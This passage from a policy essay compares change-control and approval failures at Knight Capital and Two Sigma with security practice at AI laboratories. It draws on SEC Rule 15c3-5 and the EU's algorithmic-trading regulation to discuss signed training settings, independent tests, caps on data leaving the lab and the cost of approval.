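Two Sigma's release process approved a model that its author could still change afterward. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake if it signed a training script but let the script read its settings from a database with unrestricted write access. Admission control would check the script's fingerprint at launch but would not detect later changes to the settings.

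To prevent this, the laboratory could sign the settings together with the code and make the job read only the signed copy. For values that must change while a system runs, the laboratory could set permitted ranges, as in an approved template. But a range might not stop someone from entering a plausible value intended to deceive.

The allegation about test data concerns a separate weakness. A reviewer who reads the code carefully can still approve a model that doesn't work as claimed if he relies on the author's test results. Before an AI laboratory adopts a new training method for its next large model, someone other than the inventor could repeat the key test on data the inventor did not choose.

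### What the rules require

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through them. The European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets a more detailed standard for investment firms that use trading algorithms.

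| Subject | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | No specific tests of code | Tests before deployment or a substantial update, in an environment separate from live trading |
| Approval | No explicit rule on code changes | A person chosen by senior management authorises deployments and substantial updates; a designated person reviews material changes to live systems beforehand |
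| Records | A copy of the procedures and a written description of the controls | When each material change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was |
| Limits | Controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and erroneous or duplicate orders | Limits set before deployment on instruments, orders, positions and trading venues |
| Emergency stop | No explicit requirement | The ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
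| Regular checks | A review at least once a year and certification by the chief executive | A yearly self-assessment, with stress tests at twice the highest volume of the past six months |

The American rule mainly governs the orders that leave a firm. It requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. The SEC applied that general duty to software when it faulted Knight for failing to ensure the orderly deployment of new code and for giving staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

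The EU standard regulates changes more directly, but its approval requirement is looser than two-person review. The depth of review depends on the size of the change, and the articles on approval do not explicitly prohibit the designated person from approving their own change. They also set no deadline for the reviewer. A firm could comply by checking a small change quickly, which is fast but leaves much to the reviewer's judgement.

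Staged deployment in the EU standard also goes beyond gradual installation, since the preamble calls for cautious limits on a new algorithm's trading and closer monitoring of its activity. Enforced limits on orders and positions would restrict the damage from a fault like Knight's even if every earlier check had failed. The emergency stop gives less complete protection because cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo trades that have already gone through.

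Whether a parameter change needs approval depends on what counts as "material." In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator published a briefing for national supervisors, who had been applying the rules differently from one another (ESMA, 2026). According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a material change or substantial update includes any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. This definition would cover the parameter changes alleged at Two Sigma.

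Almost every research experiment is meant to alter a model's behaviour, so applying the same definition to each run would be unworkable. The EU standard avoids this problem by requiring authorisation only for updates to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders, so a researcher can change a model freely while it cannot trade.

Regulators have recently left these duties largely unchanged. A July 2025 SEC notice proposed extending the record-keeping under Rule 15c3-5 without new costs or deadlines, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025). ESMA's non-binding briefing complements the existing requirements. The UK inherited the EU standard, and the handbook of its financial regulator, the FCA, still contained the testing rules in October 2025, in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017).

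Compliance with such rules can become a formality. Before Rule 15c3-5 took effect, Knight's compliance department and other staff concluded that the firm's controls met it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. An AI laboratory that checked its controls against a published standard in this way could also fail to consider what would happen if a system malfunctioned.

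### Where research ends and trading begins

A trading researcher can test a model on historical prices, in a simulation with no connection to the market. A bad script may give her wrong results, but it cannot place an order. She could make six changes in a day without approval and submit only the last version for live trading. This separation is the main reason a trading firm can combine fast research with strict control of changes.

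The separation needs protection in both directions. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with artificial data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate live price quotes, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also run on stale data. An AI laboratory could make a similar mistake by leaving a production training job connected to an experimental dataset.

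An AI laboratory can make a similar arrangement for research on small models by running it on separate clusters. A trading researcher can test ideas on historical prices instead of the live market, but an AI researcher whose work needs the protected weights has no substitute, so even her first experiment carries risk.

Simulation also does little to protect a trading firm's secrets. It keeps untested code away from the market, but a researcher may still be able to copy the models and code she works on. Prosecution afterwards is an uncertain remedy. In December 2026 a Manhattan jury acquitted a trader accused of stealing a former employer's code, as Brush (2026) reported in *Quant Trader Acquitted Of Stealing Lucrative Trade Secrets*.

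### Losses a firm can cap or repay

A position limit caps trading losses, but there is no exact equivalent for model weights. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the combined value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, an automatic cap of $100 million on those positions would have held the loss to about $7 million. The closest equivalent at an AI laboratory is a cap on the total data that may leave, such as the yearly cap that RAND suggests. A limit on transfer speed is weaker because a thief can continue taking data the next day, whereas a position limit holds until someone raises it.

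A trading firm can repay losses, as Two Sigma did, but a laboratory cannot undo the theft of a model. Trading firms can also detect losses by tracking their profits and positions, although the alleged manipulation at Two Sigma continued for 21 months despite the firm's monitoring.

Sabotage is a closer comparison, because an insider who changed a training setting to make a model perform worse would be doing something like what prosecutors accuse Wu of doing. Signed settings and independent tests would therefore help against sabotage in AI research, though they offer little protection against someone with permission to read the weights.

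Trading firms also have a regulator that can investigate them and publish its findings. The SEC required Knight to hire an independent consultant to examine how it developed and deployed software. Regulation did not prevent either failure, but the SEC's order against Knight describes what went wrong in far more detail than AI laboratories usually publish about their own incidents.

### Evidence drawn from failures

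The Knight and Two Sigma cases show that leaving out a check that takes little effort can be very expensive, even at a large firm with skilled staff. Both cases became public because something went badly wrong. A firm has nothing to report when a second technician finds the missed server, and it cannot report a theft it never notices. The two cases therefore cannot show how often unapproved changes cause harm or how much a second approval reduces the risk.

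The cases also contain no measurement of how much approval slows trading research. A firm could help measure this by publishing how many simulated versions its researchers try for each model they release, and how long authorisation takes. Suppose a researcher tries 50 versions at 75 minutes each, which takes about eight working days, and then waits one day for approval to trade. The wait adds about 13 per cent to the project. If she needed the same approval before every version, as a strict rule for research on protected weights would require, she would wait 50 days.
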